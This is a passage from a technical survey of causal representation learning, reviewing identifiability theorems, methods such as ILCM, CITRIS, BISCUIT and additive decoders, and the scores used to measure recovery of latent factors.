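The obvious way to apply the theorem is to train a VAE whose prior contains a causal graph. Brehmer and colleagues found that such training can get stuck on a wrong graph, because it is hard to learn the variables without the graph, or the graph without the variables. Their implicit latent causal model (ILCM) has no explicit graph during training. It works with noise values and learns a function that turns them into factors:

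1. The encoder maps each image to the noise values that would have produced it without an intervention. For the projected patch, these are (1, 0.5) before and (1, 1.8) after, since a real shadow at 0.8 with the lamp at 1 would need a sway of 1.8.
2. Only the target's noise value changes, so the model treats the coordinate with the largest change as the most probable target. It sets the other coordinates to the same value in both images, and the decoder reconstructs the images.
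3. A learned function converts the target's new noise value into a factor, given the other noise values. Training pushes the result towards a standard normal distribution that does not depend on those other values. Here the function has to subtract the lamp's 1 from 1.8, which gives the patch's position, 0.8.
4. After training, a separate algorithm extracts the graph. One version tests whether the function for the shadow gives different results when it no longer receives the lamp's noise value.

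They tested the model on simulated two-factor data, on rendered objects under coloured spotlights (Causal3DIdent) and on a simulated robot arm that presses touch-sensitive lights (CausalCircuit), where a light can also switch on other lights. The table gives a disentanglement score that equals 1 if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor.

| Data | ILCM | Same model without causal links | β-VAE |
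|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated factors | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Causal3DIdent | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ILCM found the correct graph every time when combined with a standard graph-search method, while the version without causal links got five arrows wrong on CausalCircuit. Yet on the first two datasets, that version inferred the intervention targets just as accurately as ILCM, at 96% and 98%. We would expect this from the lamp example, since the noise values show which factor someone intervened on even if the model never recovers the factor itself.

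ILCM worked reliably for up to about ten factors. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates its assumption that factors are real-valued.

### Where can one get matched pairs?

Simulators can provide exact before-and-after pairs, because a programmer can save the state of a scene, including its random numbers, change one variable and render it again.

Locatello and colleagues suggest using neighbouring frames from video of a robot arm. These come close to the required pairs, since some joint angles will have changed and others will not, but the lighting or the objects may have changed as well. In the lamp example, if the sway drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 while someone moves the lamp, both noise values change and the pair lies on neither surface. ILCM might still pick the lamp because it changed more, but the theorem no longer applies. Brehmer and colleagues doubt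 that real sequences preserve the noise exactly, and leave open whether the approximation is good enough.

Text is easier to control because an editor can change the tense of a sentence and keep the other words. The new tense can still change the tone, though, so more than one factor may change. Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts to look for concepts in language models.

Such pairs are not available in most of biology. The usual methods for reading the activity of thousands of genes break the cell open, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a drug or follow it through time. Microscopes can film a living cell, but they record far fewer of its variables. Researchers therefore compare treated cells with other, untreated cells, which is the unpaired setting of the previous section. Pairing each treated cell with the most similar untreated cell does not solve the problem,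 because each cell still has its own noise.

### Videos with known interventions

Methods for time series allow for new noise in every frame of a video, rather than assuming that the noise is shared. Many assume that the factors in each frame are independent of one another given the factors in the previous frame. All the causal arrows then run forward in time, so their direction is known. This assumption excludes the lamp and its shadow, because the shadow moves in the same frame as the lamp.

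*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption and gives the learner a record of which factors an intervention targeted before each frame, but not their new values. The interventions may be soft. A later version, iCITRIS, allows effects within a frame but requires hard interventions (*Causal Machine Learning*, 2022).

CITRIS assigns each latent coordinate to one factor, so a factor such as a three-dimensional position can have several coordinates. The distribution of each factor's coordinates depends on the previous frame and on the intervention record for that factor, but not on the records for other factors.

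Sometimes an intervention affects only part of a factor. Suppose a ball lies in one of two adjacent boxes, each one unit wide, at position 0.3, and the only available intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box, at 1.3. This changes which box the ball is in but not its position inside the box, so CITRIS puts only the choice of box in the ball's group. Lippe and colleagues call this part the "minimal causal variable". The position inside the box goes into a leftover group, along with everything else that no intervention affects. If the intervention also changed the position inside the box, the ball's group would contain the full position, so what counts as a factor here depends on which interventions the experimenter can perform.

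One test of CITRIS used rendered videos of a teapot whose position, rotation, colours and lighting changed. Each factor had a 10% chance of an intervention at every step. The best version of CITRIS explained an average of 98% of each factor's variance from that factor's own group of coordinates, and at most 1% from any other group. On the same two measures, an adapted iVAE that received the same intervention records reached 78% and 21%, and a method that assumes independent factors reached 65% and 20%.

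Part of this success comes from a small network, used in training, that predicts the intervention record from the latent coordinates and is not part of the theorem. Without it, the VAE version of CITRIS fell from 96% to 79%. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), CITRIS failed to recover the factors of a simple physical system, and even of synthetic images of it, for reasons that remain unclear.

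### Actions with unknown targets

A robot has a record of how it moved its arm but usually has no list of the factors it changed. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) does without this list by assuming that each factor has exactly two mechanisms, one for when the robot interacts with it and one for when it does not. A hidden binary variable, which depends on the robot's action and the previous state, determines which mechanism applies.

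This restriction can rule out rotations that iVAE cannot. In the earlier example of three rooms, the lamp and wall factors have means (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with equal variances, so each true factor has only two different means, 0 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate has three different means, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, which an on-off switch cannot produce.

For the general theorem, no factor's switch may be determined by another's, as it would be if two switches were always equal or always opposite. The effect of an interaction must also vary enough. For example, it can change the variance of a normal factor, or it can depend on the previous state in a different way for each factor. If the switches depend only on the action, as few as

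⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2

different actions can be enough for K factors. For 18 factors this gives six, while an earlier method for time series needs at least 37 different regimes.

Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in a simulated kitchen with 18 factors, such as the position of a plate and whether the microwave is on. The learner received the images and the location of the pixel that a user would click to interact with an object. BISCUIT's coordinates, once matched to the factors, explained 96% of the factors' variance on average, compared with 63% for the best alternative. BISCUIT could also combine factors in new ways. For example, it generated an image of a raw egg in a pan on a burning stove, although in the simulator the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on. It had trouble separating the egg from the plate, probably because their positions cannot overlap and the agent can pick up only one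 of them at a time.

In a second simulator, where a three-fingered robot handles a cube, the difference was larger, at 97% against 32%. But the alternatives failed to reconstruct the robot and the cube properly, so this comparison is weaker evidence about identifiability. BISCUIT avoids this problem by first training an autoencoder to reconstruct the images and then separating the factors.

### Sparse links between time steps

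Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume that each factor depends on only a few factors from earlier time steps, and that each action affects only a few factors. They use neither intervention records nor on-off switches. Their example is a scene with a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball. The tree's position depends only on its own past position. The robot can run into the tree, so its position depends on the past positions of both. The ball can bounce off the tree and the robot, so its position depends on the past positions of all three. The graph of these dependencies therefore has six arrows from one time step to the next.

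If we rotate the tree's and the ball's positions by 45 degrees, each new coordinate depends on all three past coordinates. The robot also depends on all three, because we need both rotated coordinates to work out where the tree is. The model now needs nine arrows instead of six, so a method that fits the data with as few arrows as possible will reject the rotation.

Sparsity helps only if the pattern of arrows distinguishes the factors. It does, for example, if every factor depends on its own past and no two factors affect each other in both directions. Actions alone can also be enough, for example if three actions each affect a different pair among three factors. The true mechanisms must also be complex enough that a wrong set of coordinates can't remove arrows by coincidence. Under these conditions, the theorem covers normally distributed factors whose means change but whose variances do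 not, a case iVAE cannot handle.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten factors and 20 observed variables. Without a penalty on the number of arrows, the method performed about as well as the alternatives. A suitable penalty raised its MCC, and it then clearly outperformed them. The penalty usually still helped, but less, when the data violated one of the theorem's assumptions. On the simulated kitchen used to test BISCUIT, the method explained 61% of the variance.

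### Mechanisms that change gradually

An on-off switch is a poor description of a car that enters a bend. Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, model such a change as a moving mixture of a few fixed mechanisms. A matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ describes how the factors affect one another over time under mechanism k, and at time t the system follows

W(t) = Σ_k α_k(t) W⁽ᵏ⁾,

where the weights α_k(t) are never negative and add up to 1. Halfway through the bend, for example, the mechanisms for the two directions of travel might each have a weight of 0.5.

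TRACE learns the factors and the fixed mechanisms from recordings in which only one mechanism is active and a label identifies it. For an unlabelled recording of a transition, it then estimates the weights in each frame by least squares and averages them over neighbouring frames. On simulated data with eight factors, the estimated weights correlated 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.72 for the best method that assumes sudden switches.

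The weights are hard to determine when many mechanisms are active at once. With seven active mechanisms and eight factors, the correlation for the weights fell to 0.46 on the most complex transitions, although that for the combined matrix W(t) stayed above 0.99. Different sets of weights can produce nearly the same shifts in the factors, so small errors in those shifts lead to large errors in the weights.

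Fan and colleagues also tested TRACE on drone footage of a turning vehicle. The true weights are unknown, so they used the direction of the vehicle's velocity as a stand-in. TRACE's weights had a correlation of 0.96 with it, against 0.24 for a method that assumes sudden switches. But tracking the centre of the vehicle gave 0.91, so most of that gap comes from the sudden-switch method fitting a smooth turn poorly. The test shows that the weights follow the turn, but not that the vehicle's dynamics are a mixture of two fixed mechanisms.

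## When can factors be recovered only in groups?

A learner may not be able to separate two factors if they always stay fixed together or change together in the data. Suppose each pair of pictures shows a scene before and after someone repaints the wall, with nothing else changed. The lamp's position z₁ and the shadow's position z₂ are the same in both pictures of every pair. The learner can separate these positions from the wall's colour z₃, but it has no basis for choosing z₁ and z₂ over mixtures of the two.

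This is block-identifiability. To state it formally, write z[k] for the factors in group k of the partition. In the version that Li, Sun and colleagues give, the learned groups must satisfy

ẑ[k] = h_k(z[π(k)]) for every k,

where π reorders the groups and each h_k is invertible. A learned group then contains all the information about one true group and none about the others, except what the factors themselves share. The condition places no restriction on the coordinates inside a group, so for the two positions h_k could return (z₁, z₂) or the lamp and the sway, (z₁, z₁ + z₂). If every group contains a single factor, the condition becomes element-wise recovery.

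### Groups that are independent of one another

Statistical independence is the oldest source of groups. For example, if a lamp is equally likely to stand anywhere on a round table, its two coordinates are dependent, because a lamp at the far left cannot also be at the front. Turning the axes by any angle gives another pair of coordinates with exactly the same distribution, so we cannot single out one pair from the data. But the wall's shade is independent of both coordinates.

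Independent subspace analysis extends linear independent component analysis to this case. It looks for groups of factors that are independent of one another and allows any dependence within a group. If the image were a linear function of the three factors, the method would return the wall's shade on its own and the lamp's two coordinates as a pair, up to a linear map within the pair.

The method does not suit groups that affect one another. It also fails for general nonlinear mixing. Even when each group has only one factor, a nonlinear rotation can mix the factors into new variables that are still independent, so independence alone cannot identify the original factors.

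### Content and style

Many image-recognition systems learn without labels through data augmentation. The training procedure crops or recolours a picture and trains an encoder to give similar outputs for the original and the altered copy. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) worked out which factors such an encoder recovers.

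They divide the factors into content c, which the alterations never change, and style s, which they may change. An image and its altered copy are

x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃).

The factors can depend on one another. Content may affect style, but style must not affect content, because changing the style would then change the content too. An alteration doesn't have to change every style factor, but each one must have some chance of changing.

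The encoder r maps an image to as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content factors. Training minimises

E‖r(x) − r(x̃)‖² − H(r(x)).

The first term penalises different outputs for the two versions. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is largest when they spread evenly over all possible values. Without it, the encoder could return the same output for every image. If the mixing function is smooth with a smooth inverse and the factors have a smooth, positive density, every smooth encoder that minimises this objective recovers the content as a block. The proof has three steps:

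1. Some encoder achieves the best possible value of both terms at once. It reads off the true content and passes each content factor through its cumulative distribution function given the previous ones, which spreads the results evenly. Any other minimiser must therefore also give both versions the same output and spread its outputs evenly.
2. If the output depended on style anywhere, it would do so over a whole region of style values, because the encoder is smooth. Some pairs would fall in that region and get different outputs, which contradicts the first step. So the output depends on the content alone.
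3. The outputs fill as many dimensions as the content has. A smooth function that folded the content over on itself would pile up outputs at the fold, and they would no longer be evenly spread. So the function from content to output is invertible.

In the room with the repainted wall, one solution for the encoder's two outputs is the lamp's position and the sway, each rescaled to be uniform. The encoder can't give the lamp's position and the shadow's position separate outputs, because those positions are dependent and evenly spread outputs must be independent. So the entropy term that makes the encoder keep the whole group also prevents it from separating dependent factors inside the group.

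Contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised training, trains an encoder to give similar outputs for versions of the same picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. With many pictures, this approximates the objective above. The theorem may therefore explain why contrastive encoders are good at recognising objects, provided that object type is part of the content.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, the encoder's output explained at least 98% of the variance in content. It explained 7% of the variance in style when all the factors were independent and every style factor changed, but 80% when content affected style. The 80% does not necessarily mean that the encoder failed, because much of the style can be predicted from the content when content affects style.

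The theorem is harder to apply when pictures are altered at the pixel level. von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with seven types of object and tested which factors an encoder kept, scoring each on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cropping does not change the type of object, yet an encoder trained on cropped pictures scored only 0.14 or 0.28 for object type, depending on the size of the crop, and kept the background colour almost perfectly. When the pictures were also recoloured, the score for object type rose to 0.97 or more. Moving things within the rendered scene instead of cropping the picture gave a score of 1.00 without recolouring. They conclude that it can be difficult to design pixel-level alterations that leave a chosen factor unchanged.

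### Several partial views

With only one kind of pair, the learner recovers one content group. It can recover more groups when several instruments record the same situation and each measures only some of the factors. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example of a patient with an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test. The X-ray shows a broken bone, the MRI shows how the fracture affected the surrounding tissue, and the blood test may reveal an infection.

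Each view is a smooth invertible function of its own subset of the factors, which may affect one another. For any set of two or more views, the content is whatever all of them share. Yao and colleagues prove that an objective like the one above, with one encoder per view, recovers this content as a block. Their running example has six factors and four views:

| View | Factors it depends on |
|---|---|
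| x₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| x₂ | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| x₃ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| x₄ | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

All four views share factors 1 and 2. The first two views share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the first and third share 1, 2, 3 and 4.

We can use recovered blocks to recover others. The intersection of two blocks is always recoverable, because we can treat the blocks as two new views and look for what they share. For example, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4} give {1, 2, 3}. We can also subtract one block from another, but only if the part we remove is independent of the part that remains. Subtracting {1, 2} from {1, 2, 3} isolates factor 3 if it is independent of factors 1 and 2. We can join two blocks only if their shared part and the two remainders are mutually independent. No combination of these steps separates factor 1 from factor 2, because every view contains both.

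Subtraction can give the wrong factor when the factors are not independent. If the learner subtracts the lamp from the block {lamp, shadow} by looking for a coordinate independent of the lamp, it gets the sway instead of the shadow.

Four views already form 11 subsets of two or more, so training separate encoders for each subset soon becomes impractical. Yao and colleagues instead train one encoder per view, along with on-off switches that select the coordinates each subset shares. They apply the entropy term to a transformed copy of the encoder's output, so the output itself can represent dependent factors separately.

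Yao and colleagues compared their method with Ada-GVAE on pairs of images in which some factors had changed. On a disentanglement score with a maximum of 1, their method scored 0.42 on one dataset and 0.30 on another, while Ada-GVAE scored 0.11 and 0.09. Theorems cover both methods, so they suspect that theirs did better because it doesn't have to reconstruct the images. Even the better scores are far from 1, so much of the remaining difficulty is in the training.

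### Additive decoders

The groups can also come from the way an image is put together, without any pairs or interventions. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) studies decoders of the form

g(z) = g₁(z[1]) + g₂(z[2]) + ⋯ + g_K(z[K]),

where each g_k draws a picture from one group of factors and the decoder adds the pictures up. Suppose the lamp appears only in the upper half of the frame and the shadow only in the lower half, and nothing else changes. One part of the decoder can draw the lamp from z₁ and another can draw the shadow from z₂.

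Additivity restricts which coordinates a rival model can use. Take the lamp's position z₁ and the wall's shade z₃, and suppose a sensor reading depends on z₁². In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, w₁ = (z₁ − z₃)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₃)/√2,

z₁² = ½w₁² + w₁w₂ + ½w₂².

The product w₁w₂ cannot be written as a function of w₁ plus a function of w₂, so no additive decoder can use the rotated coordinates. But if all the readings are linear, as in x₁ = 2z₁ + z₃ and x₂ = z₃, the rotated model is also additive, so requiring an additive decoder does not exclude it. Moving an object across an image usually changes the pixels in a strongly nonlinear way, which helps exclude such rotations. This argument relies only on the form of the decoder, so it allows the factors to depend on one another.

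An additive decoder can also draw combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose some training pictures show the lamp on the left and others show the shadow on the left, but none show both there. The decoder has learned to draw each part separately, so it can add them together. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* calls this "Cartesian-product extrapolation" because the decoder can combine any value seen for one group with any value seen for another. It cannot draw a lamp position that was absent from training. The paper's experiments confirmed that additivity was crucial for both separation and extrapolation.

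Real scenes often break the assumption that an image is the sum of separate pictures of its objects, for example when one object passes in front of another. Decoders that separate objects usually handle this with masks, which specify which object is visible at each pixel, but the theory does not cover decoders that use masks.

### Interventions on several factors at once

An experimenter often can't change one factor without changing others, and may be unable to change some factors at all. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) study what can be learned from before-and-after pairs in this situation. Brehmer and colleagues assumed a hard intervention on each factor alone, whereas Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh let a hard intervention target any set of factors. The learner knows neither the targets nor the number of factors.

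The answer depends on which factors each intervention leaves unchanged. The non-descendants of a target set are the factors outside it that no chain of arrows from the set can reach. The groups and their graph follow from three rules:

1. List the non-descendants of every target set.
2. Put two factors in the same group if every list contains either both of them or neither.
3. Draw an arrow from one group to another if any factor in the first has an arrow to any factor in the second.

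The result is called a quotient graph, and here it never contains loops. The theorem states that the pairs determine the causal model up to this coarser version. It assumes that the mixing function is smooth and invertible and that the graph is faithful, meaning it shows every conditional independence among the factors.

In an example chain, the lamp moves the shadow and a light meter responds only to the shadow. The meter's reading is now z₃, which equals z₂ + u₃. The table compares two sets of experiments.

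| Targets | Non-descendants | Groups | Quotient graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {3} | None for {1}; z₁ and z₂ for {3} | {z₁, z₂} and {z₃} | {z₁, z₂} → z₃ |
| {2} and {3} | z₁ for {2}; z₁ and z₂ for {3} | {z₁}, {z₂} and {z₃} | z₁ → z₂ → z₃ |

In the first row, someone moves the lamp in some pairs and sets the meter's reading in others. Nobody touches the shadow, so a rival model can replace it with the sway. In that model no arrow connects the lamp and the sway, and both act on the meter:

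z₃ = −z₁ + u₂ + u₃.

This fits every pair, so the learner can't determine the causal structure inside the first group. A second theorem in the paper shows that the lamp's position can still get its own coordinate here if the position is a real number, but the theorem doesn't cover the causal mechanisms.

In the second row, the projector replaces the shadow in some pairs and someone sets the meter in others. The learner recovers all three factors separately, even though nobody touches the lamp. The lamp is the only factor that never changes, and the shadow changes with the projector but not when someone sets the meter. The rival with the sway now fails because a projected patch is independent of the lamp. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh point out that the learner can isolate a factor that is not a target.

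Both rows of the table can be verified directly for this chain, but the general theorem appears to be too strong. A different system could have the lamp and the sway as the true causal variables, both acting directly on the meter, with the lamp and the meter as targets. The sway is then a non-descendant of the lamp, so the rules put all three factors in separate groups. But this system produces exactly the same pairs as the chain in the first row, where the rules leave two factors together. Both systems satisfy the stated assumptions, so no method can tell them apart. The proof seems to fail at the step that identifies an intervention by which factors stay fixed. Paired images share their noise, so the sway stays fixed when the lamp moves, even in a model where the sway is not one of the factors. Anyone applying the rules should therefore check whether a different system could produce the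 same pairs, especially if some factor is never a target.

The paper is mainly theoretical. It includes one small example of learning such a model and leaves a scalable method to future work.

### Choosing which factors to separate

A fixed partition can also require more separation than a task needs. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) lets the user choose which factors must be kept apart. In its example, hospitals in two countries record the brain activity of epilepsy patients. Sleep affects how well a drug works, and the drug affects seizures. Unrecorded socioeconomic circumstances affect both sleep and the choice of drug. A researcher who wants to generate realistic recordings for different drugs needs a drug coordinate that does not also change with sleep. It may not matter whether the drug and the seizures stay mixed.

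Under their definition, a target factor is disentangled from a set of other factors if, in every model that fits the data and the known causal graph, the target's learned coordinate depends only on factors outside that set. This can hold in one direction without holding in the other. For example, the meter's coordinate might not depend on the lamp even though the lamp's coordinate still depends on the meter.

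Graphical criteria then show which separations the data allow. As with other interventional methods, they rely on the fact that unchanged terms cancel when we compare log-densities. In the chain from lamp to shadow to meter, suppose someone changes the meter's response to the shadow in two ways. Each comparison with the original data leaves only the meter's term, which involves the shadow z₂ and the meter z₃. Two sufficiently different comparisons give two functions of these factors that every model fitting the data must reproduce. The learned coordinates for the shadow and the meter therefore can't depend on the lamp, although they may still mix with each other.

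Fewer terms cancel when factors share an unobserved cause. Suppose one draught both sways the object and shakes the meter. Before the projector comes on, a shadow in an unexpected place suggests a strong draught, and so gives information about the meter's error. A projected patch gives no such information, so intervening on the shadow changes both its own term and the meter's. The criteria of Li, Pan and Bareinboim account for this by treating factors linked by unobserved common causes together.

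Separating factors that remain in the same comparison takes more data. If two independent factors both change between environments, the criteria require four comparisons, and therefore five environments. The iVAE theorem also requires five environments for two normal factors whose means and variances change.

A hard intervention can further separate the target from the other factors. If the other factors' coordinates already do not depend on the target, and a hard intervention makes the target independent of those factors, then the target's coordinate cannot depend on them either.

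The CRID algorithm starts with a list of possible dependencies in which every learned coordinate may depend on every factor. It applies the criteria repeatedly and removes dependencies until nothing changes. The soundness theorem guarantees that each removal is correct, but not that the algorithm finds every possible removal. So a dependency that remains in the output does not prove that separation is impossible.

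Simulations agreed with the predictions. In a chain of three factors, one set of experiments separated the first factor from the other two without intervening on that first factor. In a graph with a hidden common cause, two hard interventions on one factor were enough to separate it from the other three. Comparing the two interventions cancels every other term, including any effect of the hidden cause, and leaves only the target factor's own.

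This flexibility requires the user to know the causal graph among the hidden factors and the target of every intervention. Hidden common causes must affect the image only through the factors, so a draught that also blurred the camera image would violate the assumptions.

### What if the groups have the wrong number or size?

The theorem on content and style assumes that the number of content factors is known. An encoder with fewer outputs than content factors loses information. For example, if it has one output for both the lamp and the shadow, it can return the lamp's position, the shadow's position or a mixture of the two. Each of these minimizes the objective once rescaled, so which one the encoder returns depends on chance.

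If the encoder has more outputs than there are content factors, some style enters the content group. For example, two content factors cannot spread evenly over three dimensions, so an encoder with three outputs must use some style to satisfy the entropy term, even though this makes its outputs differ between the two versions of a picture. Contrastive training only approximates the entropy term, which may weaken this effect. In their tests on rendered images, von Kügelgen and colleagues did not know the size of the content and used eight outputs. Their results changed little when they used other numbers.

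Yao and colleagues prove a theorem that applies even when the sizes of the shared groups are unknown. It relies on choosing the solution that shares the most coordinates among all those that match the views perfectly. A smaller group would leave out something the views have in common, and a larger one would make the match imperfect. This optimisation is difficult, and no match is perfect with finite data. They suggest treating the sizes as settings to tune, and their main experiment with images and captions used the true groups.

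With an additive decoder, a partition that is too fine is easier to notice than one that is too coarse. A ball's colour and position must belong to the same group, because the colour has to appear wherever the ball is, and adding an image that depends only on colour to one that depends only on position can't achieve this. A decoder that splits them will reconstruct the images badly. But if two balls share one group, the decoder still fits perfectly, since a single part can produce both. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the groups are as small as possible.

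A group that is too coarse is less useful, because changing a single coordinate may change several factors. Treating the coordinates inside a group as separate factors is riskier, because a researcher who mistook the sway's coordinate for the shadow's might wrongly conclude that the lamp has no effect on the shadow.

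## How is recovery measured, and how well do the methods work on real data?

The theorems describe what a learner can recover with unlimited data and perfect training. Researchers measure what a trained model has recovered by comparing its coordinates with the true factors on test images. They need to know those factors, so they usually use simulated data. They summarise the comparison as a score, and different scores measure different kinds of recovery.

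### Scores for factors and graphs

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests for element-wise recovery. As *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it, one computes the absolute correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate, assigns a different coordinate to each factor so that the total is as large as possible, and averages:

MCC = (1/d) Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|,

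where d is the number of factors and π is the best assignment. With ordinary (Pearson) correlations, MCC equals 1 only if each coordinate is a linear rescaling of its factor. A coordinate equal to z₁³ tracks the lamp perfectly but has a correlation of only 0.77 with z₁ if the lamp's position is normally distributed. Rank (Spearman) correlations avoid this problem because they equal 1 for any increasing function.

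R² is the share of a factor's variance that a predictor can explain from the learned coordinates. If the predictor is linear, an R² of 1 for every factor means the factors are recovered up to linear mixing. To test for block-wise recovery, one fits a flexible predictor to each learned group of coordinates separately.

The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) also start from predictors of the factors, but they record how much each predictor relies on each coordinate. Let R_ij be the importance of coordinate i for factor j, scaled so that the importances of coordinate i add up to 1. The disentanglement score of that coordinate, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, write it, is

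D_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ij log R_ij.

If the base of the logarithm is the number of factors, a coordinate scores 1 when it matters for only one factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. With two factors, a coordinate with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor across the coordinates, so it is low if a factor is spread over several of them. Informativeness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

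The interventional robustness score (IRS), which Suter and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how steady a coordinate stays when only the factors it shouldn't depend on change. For the lamp's coordinate, we hold the lamp still, change everything else and record the largest change in the coordinate. We then divide this by the largest change when the lamp can move too, and subtract the result from 1. If the two changes are 0.2 and 2, the score is 0.9.

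The usual measure for the causal graph is the structural Hamming distance, which counts missing, extra and reversed arrows. Computing it requires first matching the learned coordinates to the true factors. For example, a true graph z₁ → z₂ and a learned graph ẑ₁ → ẑ₂ look identical. But if ẑ₁ tracks z₂ and ẑ₂ tracks z₁, the learned arrow points the wrong way. Brehmer and colleagues use the DCI importances to do the matching. If the coordinates do not track individual factors, the distance has no clear meaning.

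| Score | What a perfect score should indicate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | Recovery up to order and linear scale | Mixing, if the factors are strongly correlated |
| MCC, Spearman | Recovery up to order and any monotonic scale | The same |
| R² with a linear predictor | Recovery up to linear mixing | Whether the factors have separate coordinates |
| R² for each group | All of a block's information is in its group | Information from other blocks in the same group |
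| Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness together | Element-wise recovery | Whether the scale is linear |
| IRS | Each coordinate responds to one factor only | Factors that have no coordinate |
| Graph error of 0 | The correct graph, up to the names of the factors | Errors in the coordinates themselves |

### High scores without recovery

Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.8, and both learned coordinates are copies of the first factor. The best assignment pairs the first factor with one copy, at a correlation of 1, and the second factor with the other copy, at 0.8. So

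MCC = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

The learner has not recovered the second factor, since both of its coordinates copy the first factor and contain only the information about the second that the first provides. The average R² is also misleadingly high, at (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. IRS can be perfect if we compare each coordinate with the factor that fits it best, because neither copy responds to the second factor. The disentanglement score is 0 if the predictors rely equally on both copies, but it can reach 1 if one predictor uses the first copy and the other uses the second.

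*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes a score called T-MEX that avoids this mistake. For every coordinate and every factor, it tests whether the two are still dependent once the other factors are known, then counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. In the example, the second coordinate still depends on the first factor when the second factor is known, but doesn't depend on the second factor when the first is known. Both results differ from the expected pattern, so the score is 2. A correct representation would score at most 0.1 on average if the tests had a 5% false alarm rate and never missed a real dependence. Real tests miss some dependences, especially with little data.

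Joshi and colleagues, who gave the resistor example, studied such failures systematically. They computed the coordinates directly from known factors instead of training a network to learn them, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. They proved that MCC can approach 1 for linearly mixed coordinates as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1. For example, if the coordinates are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8, although the mixing is the same.

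The scores can also mislead when the number of coordinates differs from the number of factors. Some versions of MCC score only the matched pairs when an encoder has fewer coordinates than there are factors, so an encoder that kept one factor and lost all the others still scored 1. MCC can be too low when there are more coordinates than factors. For example, an encoder might store an angle as a sine and a cosine, which determine the angle together but not separately. As Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more coordinates, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though no information was lost. The disentanglement score can instead be too high when there are extra coordinates. For linearly mixed coordinates, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

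Even random numbers can score well. With half as many coordinates as test samples, and as many coordinates as factors, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. This happens because MCC picks the best match among many chance correlations. For m coordinates and n samples, the expected score of noise is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

This is only about 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples, so a score as high as 0.83 suggests a very small test set. Joshi and colleagues advise against relying on MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per coordinate, and recommend always reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size.

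They also reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA published between 2020 and 2025. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 of the papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. For correlated factors they recommend R², which is reasonable if the claim is recovery up to linear mixing. But in the example with two copies, we can detect the failure from R² only if we look at the second factor separately and notice that its score of 0.64 is exactly what we would get by predicting it from the first factor alone.

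### An optical system with known factors

Real data with known factors are rare, because someone has to control or measure every factor. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a "light tunnel", a closed chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotatable polarising filters between them. The five factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so the experimenters can impose any causal model on them, but the mixing function that turns the factors into images is a real physical process.

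The physics is simple. The filters scale the light reaching the camera by approximately

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂),

plus a small constant because crossed filters still let some light through. This depends only on the difference between the two angles, but reflections at the edge of the picture also reveal the individual angles. A network trained with labels reliably recovered all five factors from the images, so the information was available.

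Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues for unpaired interventions, the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, and CITRIS for time series. They generated the factors to suit each method's assumptions. They repeated every test on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
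|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: MCC (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive method: graph errors (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: variance explained by a factor's own group (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: most variance explained by a wrong group (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated images, so Gamella and colleagues attribute its failure on the real ones to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filters change the strength of both effects. The method assumes that the same factors always give exactly the same image. It must also detect small differences between environments, which noise can hide. Five training runs on the same real data produced very different graphs.

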